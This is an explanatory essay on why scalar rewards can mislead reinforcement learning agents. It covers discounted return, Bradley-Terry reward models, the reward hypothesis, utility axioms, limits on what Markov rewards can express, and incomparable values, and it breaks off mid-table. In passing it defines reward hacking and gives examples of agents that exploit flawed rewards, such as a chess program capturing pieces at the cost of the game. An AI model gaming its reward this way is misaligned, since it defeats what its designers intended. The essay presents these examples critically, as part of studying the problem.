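# Why precise scalar rewards can mislead reinforcement learning agents

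## What does a reinforcement learning agent optimise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers use it to control robots, play board games and train the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The reward is a single real number that arrives after each step or at the end of a task, and it alone defines the agent's goal. The designers' own goals are often less precise, because they may be unsure what they want, disagree about it, or want different things on different days. The training algorithm still treats a reward of 7.3 the same way whether it is a stopwatch measurement or a person's guess.

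### A robot with a parcel

A designer might want a robot to carry parcels along a hospital corridor quickly and without breaking them. At each time step, which lasts one minute in this example, the robot is in a state that covers its position, its speed and what it is carrying. The robot takes an action, such as driving fast or slowly, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

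The standard account of this set-up is *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto require the state to include everything about the past that affects the future, which they call the Markov property. They also observe that states and actions can be long lists of readings and settings, while rewards are always single numbers.

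Suppose the designer sets the reward at −1 for every minute on the way, plus 10 for a parcel that arrives intact, or minus 20 for one that arrives broken. Driving fast takes two minutes and breaks one parcel in ten. Driving slowly takes four minutes and breaks none. To compare the two, the agent needs a way of adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual one is the discounted return:

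G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0 the agent cares only about the next reward; as γ approaches 1 it gives distant rewards almost full weight. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. Because the same policy can lead to different outcomes, the agent maximises the average return over all of them, weighted by their probabilities. For a policy π, this expected discounted return is:

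J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a fast trip that goes well earns −1 and then +9, a return of 7.1. A fast trip that breaks the parcel earns −1 and then −21, a return of −19.9. One fast trip in ten breaks the parcel, so the expected return of driving fast is 4.40. A slow trip earns −1 three times and then +9, a return of 3.85, so the best policy is to drive fast. The robot begins by choosing more or less at random, and over many trips training shifts it towards the choice with the higher expected return.

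That conclusion depends on the breakage penalty and on γ. If the penalty is 30 instead of 20, the expected return from driving fast drops to 3.50 and the robot should drive slowly. The ranking changes at a penalty of about 26. It also reverses if the penalty stays at 20 but γ is set to 1, which gives driving fast an expected return of 5 and driving slowly 6. A hospital manager who is quite sure that breakages are worse than delays may have no opinion on whether the penalty should be 25 or 27.

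### Where the number comes from

The designer in this example wrote the reward as a formula. Such formulas are often weighted sums of sensor measurements. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) describe a driving task in which trip duration in seconds stands for saving time, cost in dollars for saving money, and peak acceleration or jerk for avoiding collisions. These measures can match the goals imperfectly. For example, a car that brakes hard to avoid hitting a pedestrian also records a high peak acceleration. Shi and Knox report that even experts commonly arrive at their formulas by trial and error, and that the results still suffer from reward hacking, in which behaviour earns a high reward without achieving what the designer intended.

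For some tasks, a verifier can check the answer directly. A verifier is a program or model that returns a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of asking a language model for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A script extracts the final answer and compares it with 77, regardless of how the model reached it. For computer code, the script runs a set of tests and returns 1 only if every test passes, though some developers give partial credit. In the hospital, a scanner at the ward door could return 1 whenever an undamaged parcel arrives within five minutes. This reward would be easy to defend but coarse, because a two-minute delivery and a four-minute delivery would receive the same reward.

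A script cannot determine whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear and helpful, to take another of Lambert's examples. For qualities like these, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns from many such comparisons to score any response, and that score serves as the reward. The prompt is the state, and the whole response is a single action. The response gets one score at the end, with no discounting, so the return equals the reward.

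Developers often combine these sources. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, had a long training stage on problems with checkable answers and a final stage that used both verifiers and reward models. However the sources are combined, the learning algorithm receives only a number, without any record of which source produced it.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison yields an order, and a reward has to be a quantity. Most reward models bridge the gap with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the chance of a person preferring option A to option B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

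P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Solving the formula for the score gap gives the natural logarithm of the odds of the observed preference. Suppose 100 nurses watch recordings of two deliveries and 75 prefer delivery A. The odds are 3 to 1 and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so A should score about 1.1 points more than B.

| Share preferring A | Odds | Score gap |
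|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.4 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |

The network reaches the gap in training by adjusting its scores to reduce a penalty. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's actual choice. With the nurses' 75 to 25 split, the average penalty is 0.69 for a gap of 0, falls to its minimum of 0.56 at a gap of 1.1, and rises to 0.63 at a gap of 2. Widening the gap beyond 1.1 reduces the total penalty on the 75 majority choices, but increases the total on the 25 dissenting choices by more.

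Once these scores become rewards, it is easy to forget that only the differences between them mean anything. Adding 100 to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, accordingly calls a reward model "not an absolute measurement device" and recommends judging it by how well it predicts fresh comparisons and by the behaviour it produces. The gap between two scores also reflects how often people chose one option over the other, not how much better they thought it was. Lambert recounts that some early projects asked people to mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but reduced each answer to a plain choice before training the reward model.

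The formula also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. If 75 per cent of people prefer A to B, and 75 per cent prefer B to a third delivery, C, the scores of A, B and C can be 2.2, 1.1 and 0. The formula then predicts that 90 per cent will prefer A to C, but the actual share may differ.

### The reward hypothesis and precise evaluation

The reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004, is the general justification for this approach. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical signal the agent receives. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* concedes that this might look limiting and responds with examples. A robot learning to walk can be rewarded in proportion to its forward motion, a maze runner can receive −1 for every step before it escapes, and a chess program can receive +1 for a win and −1 for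 a loss. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out, rather than confirming or refuting the hypothesis, the axioms a goal must satisfy for it to hold.

The hypothesis is only that a suitable reward exists. Anyone who trains an agent on an actual reward and relies on the result assumes something stronger, which we can call "precise evaluation". It combines four assumptions, any one of which can fail for the delivery robot while the others hold.

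A scalar reward gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being indifferent, as someone might be between an apple and a banana, from having no preference at all, as when someone cannot rank justice against mercy. Suppose a robot must either deliver a patient's medicine late or knock over a photograph of a dead relative. If the designer cannot rank these outcomes, the reward formula will still assign a number to each, and the robot will act on a ranking that the designer does not hold.

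The values must also be consistent with one another. Suppose 75 per cent of nurses prefer delivery A to B, 75 per cent prefer B to C, and 75 per cent prefer C to A. No three numbers can reproduce this cycle. The Bradley-Terry model fits these votes best by giving all three deliveries the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair. A robot trained on those scores would treat the three as interchangeable. Such cycles occur in practice, and *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, lists them among the problems with preference data on complex material.

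A further assumption is that the values do not depend on context missing from the state. Suppose half the parcels hold paper towels, for which a breakage deserves a penalty of 10, and half hold blood samples, for which it deserves 100. With separate penalties, the robot would move quickly with the towels and slowly with the blood. If the state does not record the contents, the designer has to choose one penalty for both. The average, 55, is far above the switching point of 26, so the robot would move slowly with the towels too. Hidden context also affects people who compare responses. Lambert notes that their preferences depend on how a screen displays the options, and can shift as they label many examples in a row.

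Finally, precise evaluation requires a reward that measures the values without error. Suppose the correct breakage penalty is 30, so the robot should drive slowly, but the scanner at the ward door records half the broken parcels as intact. The measured return from driving fast then rises from 3.50 to 5.30, compared with 3.85 for driving slowly. Training will produce a robot that drives fast and breaks one parcel in ten, even though its reward curve looks healthy.

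Well before chatbots had reward models, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) gave three reasons why people find it hard to specify a reward. First, they know roughly which states and actions are good or bad, but find it extremely difficult to say by exactly how much. Second, they have to say it for every combination of state and action. One of the paper's test problems, sharing three units of computing resource between two servers, had 900 combinations. Third, people tend to confuse immediate reward with long-term value. For example, a robot at the ward door is in a good position because it is about to make a delivery. A designer who therefore adds a reward for being at the door rewards the same success twice, and may end up with a robot that waits there.

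Regan and Boutilier also pointed out that an engineer can watch how a robot moves from one state to the next, and learn those dynamics from data, but nobody can watch a reward in the same way, except in special settings with simple, objective measures of performance. They called the observability of reward a "convenient fiction" of the reinforcement learning literature. Verifiers work in such special settings, but the remark still applies to reward models, because people supply only choices, and the scores behind those choices have to be inferred with the Bradley-Terry model.

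They responded with a method for finding good policies from rough bounds on the reward. The parcel example shows why this can work. The robot should drive slowly at any penalty from 30 to 300, so a designer who knows only that the penalty lies in that range can still choose the right policy.

### Three different faults

An agent trained on a scalar reward can behave badly because of at least three faults, and each needs a different fix. People tend to blame "the reward" for all of them.

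Sometimes no scalar can express the goal. The nurses' circular preferences are a small example, because no three numbers can reproduce them, however accurate the scanner is or however many nurses vote. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* argues that no scalar reward can express whole families of natural tasks, including some with several objectives and some that require caution about risk.

More often a suitable scalar exists and the agent has received a different one, as with the scanner that misses broken parcels. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives another example, a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and may learn to capture them even at the cost of losing the game. In these cases it is enough to follow Sutton and Barto's advice that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished". A better scanner, or a reward for winning alone, removes the fault.

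The remaining fault is that the agent trusts the scalar too much. Suppose the hospital manager thinks the breakage penalty should be between 20 and 30, and the designer enters 25, a reasonable estimate. At 25, driving fast is worth 3.95 and driving slowly 3.85, so a robot that maximises expected return will drive fast on every trip, just as it would if the difference were a thousand times larger. A robot that considered the whole range would have a reason to ask someone before choosing a speed, but this one doesn't, because it has no record that 25 was a guess.

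## Which goals can be written as a single number?

A reward can express a goal only if the goal has a certain structure, which the nurses' circular votes lacked. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out most of this structure in the 1940s, for people choosing between gambles.

### Four axioms and a utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A guaranteed outcome is a lottery with one entry. They found four conditions, or axioms, under which a person's choices amount to maximising the average of some number assigned to each outcome. Bowling and colleagues apply these axioms to reinforcement learning by treating each outcome as a history, the full sequence of what an agent observed and did.

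Completeness, as in precise evaluation, means that for any two dishes on a menu, a diner either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Transitivity means that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice.

Independence is less obvious. Bowling and colleagues illustrate it with two coins that are weighted the same way. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other gives a banana. A person who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin whatever the weighting, because the coins differ only in the prize for heads.

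Continuity rules out infinitely strong preferences. If someone likes apples best, then bananas, then chocolate, there must be some probability of getting the apple at which a gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good to them as a guaranteed banana. This is plausible even when the worst outcome is death, since most people accept a small risk of being killed when they cross a busy road to buy a better sandwich.

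By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that assigns each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. These utilities come from the break-even points. If the apple has a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0, and the person is indifferent between getting the banana for certain and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the apple and a 30 per cent chance of the chocolate, then the banana has a utility of 0.7. Differences in utility measure one person's attitude to gambles, and need not match the differences between scores in the Bradley-Terry model.

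The zero and unit of a reward scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. They treat rewards as a notation whose meaning is the ranking of policies it produces.

### From utility to reward

The four axioms already yield a reward of a kind. Write u(h) for the utility of a history h, and h·t for the same history with one more step, t, added at the end. The reward for the step can then be the utility it adds:

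r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

If the history of a delivery has a utility of 0 at the start and 2, 5 and 4 after successive minutes, the rewards are the changes in utility, 2, 3 and −1, which add up to the final 4. Bowling and colleagues therefore regard the reward hypothesis as trivially true for any goal that satisfies the four axioms, provided the reward may depend on the history h. This condition is demanding because whoever computes the reward may need to remember everything that has happened. Standard algorithms instead assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step.

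Bowling and colleagues found the one further axiom that makes a Markov reward possible. They call it temporal γ-indifference, and it concerns what happens when the same step comes before two different futures. Write t·A for the step t followed by the future A. For each step there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any futures A and B, the person is indifferent between these two lotteries:

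- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

When γ(t) is 1, both lotteries are even chances, and the person does not mind which of the two futures the step delays. In general, applying the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to both lotteries and multiplying through by 1 + γ(t) gives:

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

Moving terms across gives u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]. A shared first step can shrink the gap between two futures, but it cannot reverse it. Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone. With h in place of A, the equation becomes:

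u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Applying this repeatedly to the rest of the history gives the discounted return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. The converse is also true, so a Markov reward exists if and only if all five axioms hold.

Ordinary preferences often break the fifth axiom. A diner who prefers soup to salad as a single course may prefer salad after a first course of soup. Adding the same first course to both options reverses the preference, which would require a negative γ.

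### A goal that no reward expresses

Suppose the hospital's robot starts each trip from the north lift or the south lift with equal probability, and can turn left or right from either. The manager wants it to turn one way from the north lift and the other way from the south lift, so that staff who see it turn can tell which lift it used. The manager does not mind which direction goes with which lift.

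There are four policies. Write LR for turning left from the north lift and right from the south lift, and name the others in the same way. LR and RL are acceptable, while LL and RR are not. A reward has to put a number on each turn from each lift, say a for left from the north, b for right from the north, c for left from the south and d for right from the south. The expected rewards are:

| Policy | Acceptable? | Expected reward |
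|---|---|---|
| LR | Yes | (a + d)/2 |
| RL | Yes | (b + c)/2 |
| LL | No | (a + c)/2 |
| RR | No | (b + d)/2 |

The two acceptable policies have a combined expected reward of (a + b + c + d)/2, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, their combined total would be higher too, so no values of a, b, c and d can produce that ranking. If the two acceptable policies tie for the highest score, the two unacceptable ones must tie with them.

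The designer could pick one arrangement. If a and d are 1 and b and c are 0, LR scores 1 and the robot will learn it. But RL, which would serve the staff just as well, scores 0, below the useless LL and RR, which score 0.5 each. The reward produces acceptable behaviour only if training reaches LR.

The goal violates independence. A robot that tosses a coin at the start of each trip to choose between LR and RL will produce all four outcomes (left or right, from the north or the south) equally often. So will a robot that tosses a coin between LL and RR. The two mixtures are the same lottery over outcomes, yet independence would require the mixture of the two better policies to beat the mixture of the two worse ones. The manager has a good reason to reject this requirement, because a robot that chooses by coin toss gives the staff no information. The manager values a pattern across both lifts,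 which doesn't appear in any single trip.

A small change to a goal can make it expressible as a scalar reward. If the manager only wanted the robot to turn left from at least one lift, a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right would score the three acceptable policies at 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the unacceptable one, RR, at 0.

### What counts as a task

The left-right example is slightly adapted from one in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021). They consider three ways a designer might define a task: naming a set of acceptable policies, ranking policies from better to worse (leaving some pairs unranked), or ranking trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. One trajectory task, for example, is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else get to a halfway point in under twenty. Abel and colleagues proved that each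 kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

Some of these cases are uninteresting, such as a requirement to treat two policies differently when they differ only in a place the robot never reaches. Others are natural. Suppose a robot on a grid may pick any direction but must always move in it, and its state records only its position. If "always north" and "always east" both earn the highest possible return, so does a policy that zigzags between the two, which breaks the requirement.

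To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward. The share that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The problem is therefore not confined to a few contrived examples, but designers do not choose their goals at random, so these results do not show how often a real project will run into it. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies, and so avoid this limit.

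A reward can always express a single target policy if that policy takes one definite action in each state. The designer can give 0 for every action the policy would take and −1 for every other action. This is why Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define a task more strictly, as a complete ranking of all policies. They argue that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

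### Several objectives, risk and what could have happened

Some goals combine several rewards, such as speed, safety and energy use. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a goal's ranking of policies only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards gives the same ranking.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of its visit counts, with the rewards as weights. A visit count is the expected number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state, with later visits discounted. If the combined ranking depends only on the separate returns, two policies that tie on every separate return must also tie on the single reward. By linear algebra, a weighted sum of visit counts that is always equal for such policies must be a weighted sum of the separate returns. The left-right example fails for the same reason, because the visit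 counts of LR and RL add up to those of LL and RR, so their returns must too.

Many familiar ways of combining objectives are not weighted sums. These are the four that Skalse and Abate examine, along with the special cases in which one reward is enough:

| Rule | In the hospital | One reward is enough if |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Fewest breakages, with speed only as a tie-breaker | Only one objective makes any difference |
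| Best worst case | Raise the score of the worst-served ward | The same ward is always worst served |
| Targets met | Meet as many service targets as possible | No policy changes which targets the robot meets |
| Limit | Maximise speed within a breakage limit | The objectives agree, or the limit never makes a difference |

A scalar reward can make strict priority's best policy come out on top, but it cannot reproduce strict priority's complete ranking of policies. Suppose the reward is −1 a minute, without discounting, and −M for a broken parcel. As before, fast trips take two minutes and break one parcel in ten, while slow trips take four minutes and break none. Any M above 20 makes slow driving the best policy, as strict priority requires. Now suppose one robot takes ten minutes per trip and breaks nothing, while a second drives slowly except for one fast trip in a million. Strict priority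 ranks the first robot higher, because the second breaks one parcel in ten million. Under the reward, the second robot scores higher unless M is above about 60 million, and for any larger M a still rarer fast trip reverses the ranking again. No single M works for every comparison because strict priority violates continuity: no saving of time makes up for even the smallest extra risk. A designer who only needs the best policy to be right can still use this reward with a large enough M.

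A goal that includes a limit can be harder to express as a single number. Suppose the hospital will accept a breakage rate of up to one parcel in twenty and wants the fastest deliveries within that limit. The best policy is to drive fast on a random half of the trips, which gives an average of three minutes per trip. No value of M makes this the only best policy. Below 20, always driving fast scores best. Above 20, always driving slowly scores best, and at exactly 20 every mixture scores the same.

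Caution about risk is also hard to express with a Markov reward. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as the square root of the total. The square root of 5 is about 2.24, while the gamble's average utility is only 1.66. But with a square root, the first point collected adds 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32, so the reward for the same event would have to depend on how much the agent had already collected. A Markov reward cannot do this. Skalse and Abate proved that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns can differ only in their zero point and unit of measurement, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. This rules out the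 square root and all the other standard formulas for caution.

Their third class, which they call modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot might be required to always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. In any one building, the designer could list the places with no way back and penalise each one. But no single reward works in every building, because a corridor that is a dead end in one may be a through route in another.

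Engineers can still train agents on many of these goals. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms that handle strict priorities, limits and caution about risk. Abel and Ho list other ways to write goals, many more expressive than a Markov reward. Markov rewards remain attractive because they make planning easy by letting an algorithm work out the value of a long plan from the values of its parts.

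### Adding history to the state

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that many of these failures come from a poor description of the state. If the robot on the grid remembers its last direction, the designer can reward it for repeating that direction. A cautious agent can keep a running total of its rewards. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds such a running quantity, called the stock, to the state, which widens the range of goals a planning algorithm can provably solve.

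The same approach works for the left-right goal if the robot visits both lifts on every trip, one after the other. Bowling and colleagues point out that the goal then breaks only the fifth axiom, because the better turn at the second lift depends on the turn taken at the first. Once the state records the first turn, the designer can reward the opposite turn at the second lift. Some researchers do this with a reward machine, a small program that tracks which events have occurred and changes the reward accordingly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a two-state environment in which reward machines can produce a ranking of policies that Markov rewards cannot.

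The number of possible histories grows quickly, however. Ten yes-or-no observations can form 1,024 different histories, and thirty can form more than a billion, most of which the agent will never see in training. It is therefore useful to know how little history is enough. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) looks for the coarsest addition to the state that still allows step-by-step evaluation, which for the two lifts is a single bit.

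No amount of memory helps when a goal violates independence. In the original left-right example, each trip starts from only one lift, so there is no earlier turn to remember. The breakage limit violates independence too. Always driving slowly is better than always driving fast, because always driving fast exceeds the limit. But mixing each policy half and half with slow driving reverses the preference, because slow mixed with slow still takes four minutes a trip, while fast mixed with slow takes three and just meets the limit.

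This explains much of the disagreement about whether the hypothesis is true. *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, an earlier version of Skalse and Abate's work, treats caution about risk as a counterexample because no Markov reward can express it. A reward that depends on the history can express it, so caution is not a counterexample for anyone who allows such rewards. The left-right goal and the breakage limit are stronger counterexamples because neither kind of reward can express them.

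### Are the exceptions irrational?

A defender can also argue that preferences which violate the axioms are confused, and that a designer should correct them before building anything. The best-known argument of this kind is the money pump, which supports transitivity. Suppose a nurse prefers the early shift to the late shift, the late shift to the night shift, and the night shift to the early shift. She has the night shift. A colleague offers her the late shift for a small fee, then the early shift for another fee, then the night shift for a third. She prefers each shift to the one she has, so she accepts every time and ends up back on the night shift, having paid three fees. The colleague could repeat this for as long as she has money.

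The main objection is that the nurse can look ahead. Suppose she knows that there will be exactly three offers, in this order. She can foresee that if she accepts the second offer and takes the early shift, she will then pay to swap it for the night shift, which she likes less than the late shift she now has. So she refuses the second offer and keeps the late shift, having paid one fee for a real improvement. Her preferences are still circular, but the money pump fails. Defenders of transitivity have designed pumps that work even on people who look ahead, though these need further assumptions about how such people plan. The argument shows at most that acting on circular preferences can cost money. It does not show which of the nurse's three preferences the designer should discard.

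Bowling and colleagues argue for independence from what they call sequential consistency, the principle that what an agent should do next should not depend on pasts that never happened. The breakage limit violates this principle. Once the coin has come up "fast", the robot faces a trip with a one-in-ten chance of breakage, twice the limit. The trip is acceptable only because the robot might have driven slowly if the coin had landed the other way.

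The manager could reply that the limit applies to a year's deliveries, and that the slow trips do happen. That is reasonable, but it changes the goal. If the hospital cares about the number of parcels broken in a year, the designer can add a running count to the state and base the reward on it, but if it cares about the average chance of breakage, the violation remains. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things have many goals of this second type, such as gathering food while keeping the risk of death within bounds. They accept that a scalar reward can handle priorities that change with circumstances, since the state can include those circumstances.

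The diner who wants salad after soup is not being irrational. The fifth axiom describes goals that are convenient for reinforcement learning, but a rational person's goals don't have to satisfy it.

Psychologists have also found that people's choices often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person can have a consistent goal and still pursue it inconsistently. This defends the theorem, but it is less helpful to a developer whose reward model learns from people's choices, because the inconsistencies are part of the data. A scalar fitted to those choices is always consistent, but it may not match what the people would want after careful thought.

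### A reward can exist and still be unknown

If a goal passes every test, the theorems guarantee that a suitable reward exists, but finding it can require knowledge the designer doesn't have.

Abel and colleagues proved that a reward can express a task in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know which environment the agent will face before writing the reward.

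Abel and colleagues provide efficient algorithms that either construct a reward for a task or determine that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm treats the reward for each action in each state as an unknown and looks for values that rank every acceptable policy above the unacceptable policies that differ from it in one action. They tested this on a small grid with a goal square and a fire, where the agent sometimes slips sideways and only two very cautious policies were acceptable. An agent trained on the constructed reward quickly learned one of them, while the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. But the algorithm needed those two policies as input, and a designer who can already say how the agent should act in every state has much less need of reinforcement learning.

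The algorithm of Bowling and colleagues starts from preferences instead. It sorts short histories from worst to best, then places each one on a scale by searching for its break-even lottery. For the parcels, the manager is asked what chance of breakage would exactly cancel out a saving of two minutes. If the answer is 8 per cent, a breakage is as bad as 25 minutes of delay, and if it is 7 per cent, nearly 29 minutes. The continuity axiom guarantees that an exact break-even point exists, but it does not provide a way to find it.

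## What if two outcomes cannot be ranked?

A manager who cannot name the exact break-even point between two outcomes may not have one. The robot's choice between delivering medicine late and knocking over a photograph may be such a case. Two outcomes are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good, which violates completeness. Many philosophers call such outcomes incommensurable.

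### The small-improvement test

The best-known example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, one of his students had to choose between leaving to fight with the Free French and staying with his mother, who had already lost a son. Wang (2025) adds in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the student can estimate well how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be without him, but he still finds neither option better.

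Two options that cannot be ranked might be exactly equal. We can test this by making one of them slightly better. Suppose the student learns that he would be a little more useful to the Free French than he thought. If the options had been equal, he would now prefer to join them. But he would probably be as torn as before, so the options were not equal.

Call fighting A, staying B, and the slightly improved version of fighting A+. The student makes three judgements:

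- Neither A nor B is better.
- A+ is better than A.
- A+ is not better than B.

No scalar reward r can reproduce all three judgements. Since neither A nor B is better, r(A) must equal r(B). Since A+ is better than A, r(A+) must be higher than r(A), and therefore higher than r(B). That would make A+ better than B, which contradicts the last judgement. A finer scale would not help, because the argument works for an improvement of any size.

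A designer might try to keep a scalar reward by ignoring small differences in utility. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an evaluator who can tell two options apart only if their utilities differ by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 1 and utilities of 4.5 for A, 5 for B and 5.6 for A+, she would make the same three judgements as the student.

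A utility threshold cannot explain some judgments once both options can improve. Suppose the medicine could arrive nine minutes late instead of ten, and the photograph could fall without its glass breaking. A manager might consider each change a clear improvement, yet not clearly prefer the nine-minute delay to the broken glass, or the unbroken glass to the ten-minute delay. If a clear preference requires a utility difference of more than 1, the two improvements must raise the pair's combined utility by more than 2. But the lack of a clear preference in the other two comparisons means that each improved outcome is at most 1 above the other original, so the combined rise is at most 2. Benavoli and colleagues therefore distinguish poor discernment from true incomparability, which arises when a person has several utilities in mind.

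### Is the difficulty only ignorance?

The small-improvement test rules out equality, but not ignorance about which option is better. If two sealed envelopes held unknown amounts of money, adding a euro to one would not reveal which is worth more, even though there is a definite answer. Some philosophers, including Paul Forrester, think hard choices are like this. On their view, one of the student's options may well be better, but he cannot tell which.

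This distinction matters to anyone designing a reward. If the manager merely doesn't know how the outcomes rank, a correct scalar exists and further study might find it, but no correct scalar exists if the outcomes are incomparable.

In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) answers the ignorance view with a case that contains no hidden facts. A diner tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and considers only which tastes better to her at that moment. She finds that neither does. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier, but still not tastier than the sorbet. The diner is the authority on her own taste, within a margin of error, and if the improvement might fall within that margin, she can add more cream.

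The sorbet example applies less reliably to Sartre's student, because his tastes do not determine what he owes his mother. For such cases, Chang argues that people need only practical certainty. Someone walking to work can be sure enough that the kitchen light is off that they don't go back to check. They can be equally sure that neither of two options is better and that the two are not equal. This argument is weaker, because someone who simply did not know how the options compared might feel just as sure.

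Chang argues that options like these can still be compared, and that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. When one option is better, the difference between them has a size and a direction, and when they are equal it has neither. When they are on a par, it has a size but no direction. The sorbet and the pie taste quite different, but that difference does not make either one better.

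The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Chang's main argument that such options are still comparable. The argument uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. If one small step in a single respect can never make comparable things incomparable, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. The premise about small steps is the weak point, because similar reasoning would prove that a man who loses one hair at a time never goes bald.

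A scalar reward can only rank one option above the other or give them the same value, so it misrepresents options that are on a par or strictly incomparable.

Another possible explanation is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so that it is neither true nor false that fighting is better than staying. Espinoza (2008) objects in *The Small Improvement Argument* that the test cannot distinguish this kind of vagueness from incomparability. The philosopher Luke Elson argues that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these choices. If that is right, many different scalars would be acceptable ways of making "better" precise, and a designer who picked one would be adding precision that the concept lacks.

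Another argument for completeness is practical and resembles the money pump. Suppose a musician finds a career in law incomparable with her own, and switches. She later switches back to a slightly worse career in music, which is also incomparable with law. She had no reason to refuse either move, yet she ends up worse off than she began. But she didn't have to switch, and she could have avoided the loss by never accepting an option worse than one she had already given up. The philosopher John Broome defends a similar rule, under which choosing law over her music career also meant rejecting every worse career in music. An agent that follows such a rule needs a record of its earlier choices.

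### Utility without completeness

*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without assuming that every two options can be compared. Aumann considered this assumption, called completeness, perhaps the most questionable of their axioms because he found it hard to accept even as an ideal.

In Aumann's theory, if a person prefers A to B, then A has the higher utility, but A can also have the higher utility when the person has no preference between them. In 1964, Aumann reported that one of the theory's theorems was false as stated but held under stronger conditions, such as when a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

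A single utility function cannot show which pairs lack a ranking, but a set of them can. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that preferences satisfying the standard axioms other than completeness correspond to a set of utility functions, for a broad class of prizes. One option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an average utility.

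Suppose the manager thinks that knocking over the photograph is as bad as a delay of somewhere between 5 and 15 minutes, and that no figure in that range is more correct than the others. The two ends of the range give these utilities:

| Outcome | Photograph counts as 5 minutes | Photograph counts as 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine 10 minutes late | −10 | −10 |
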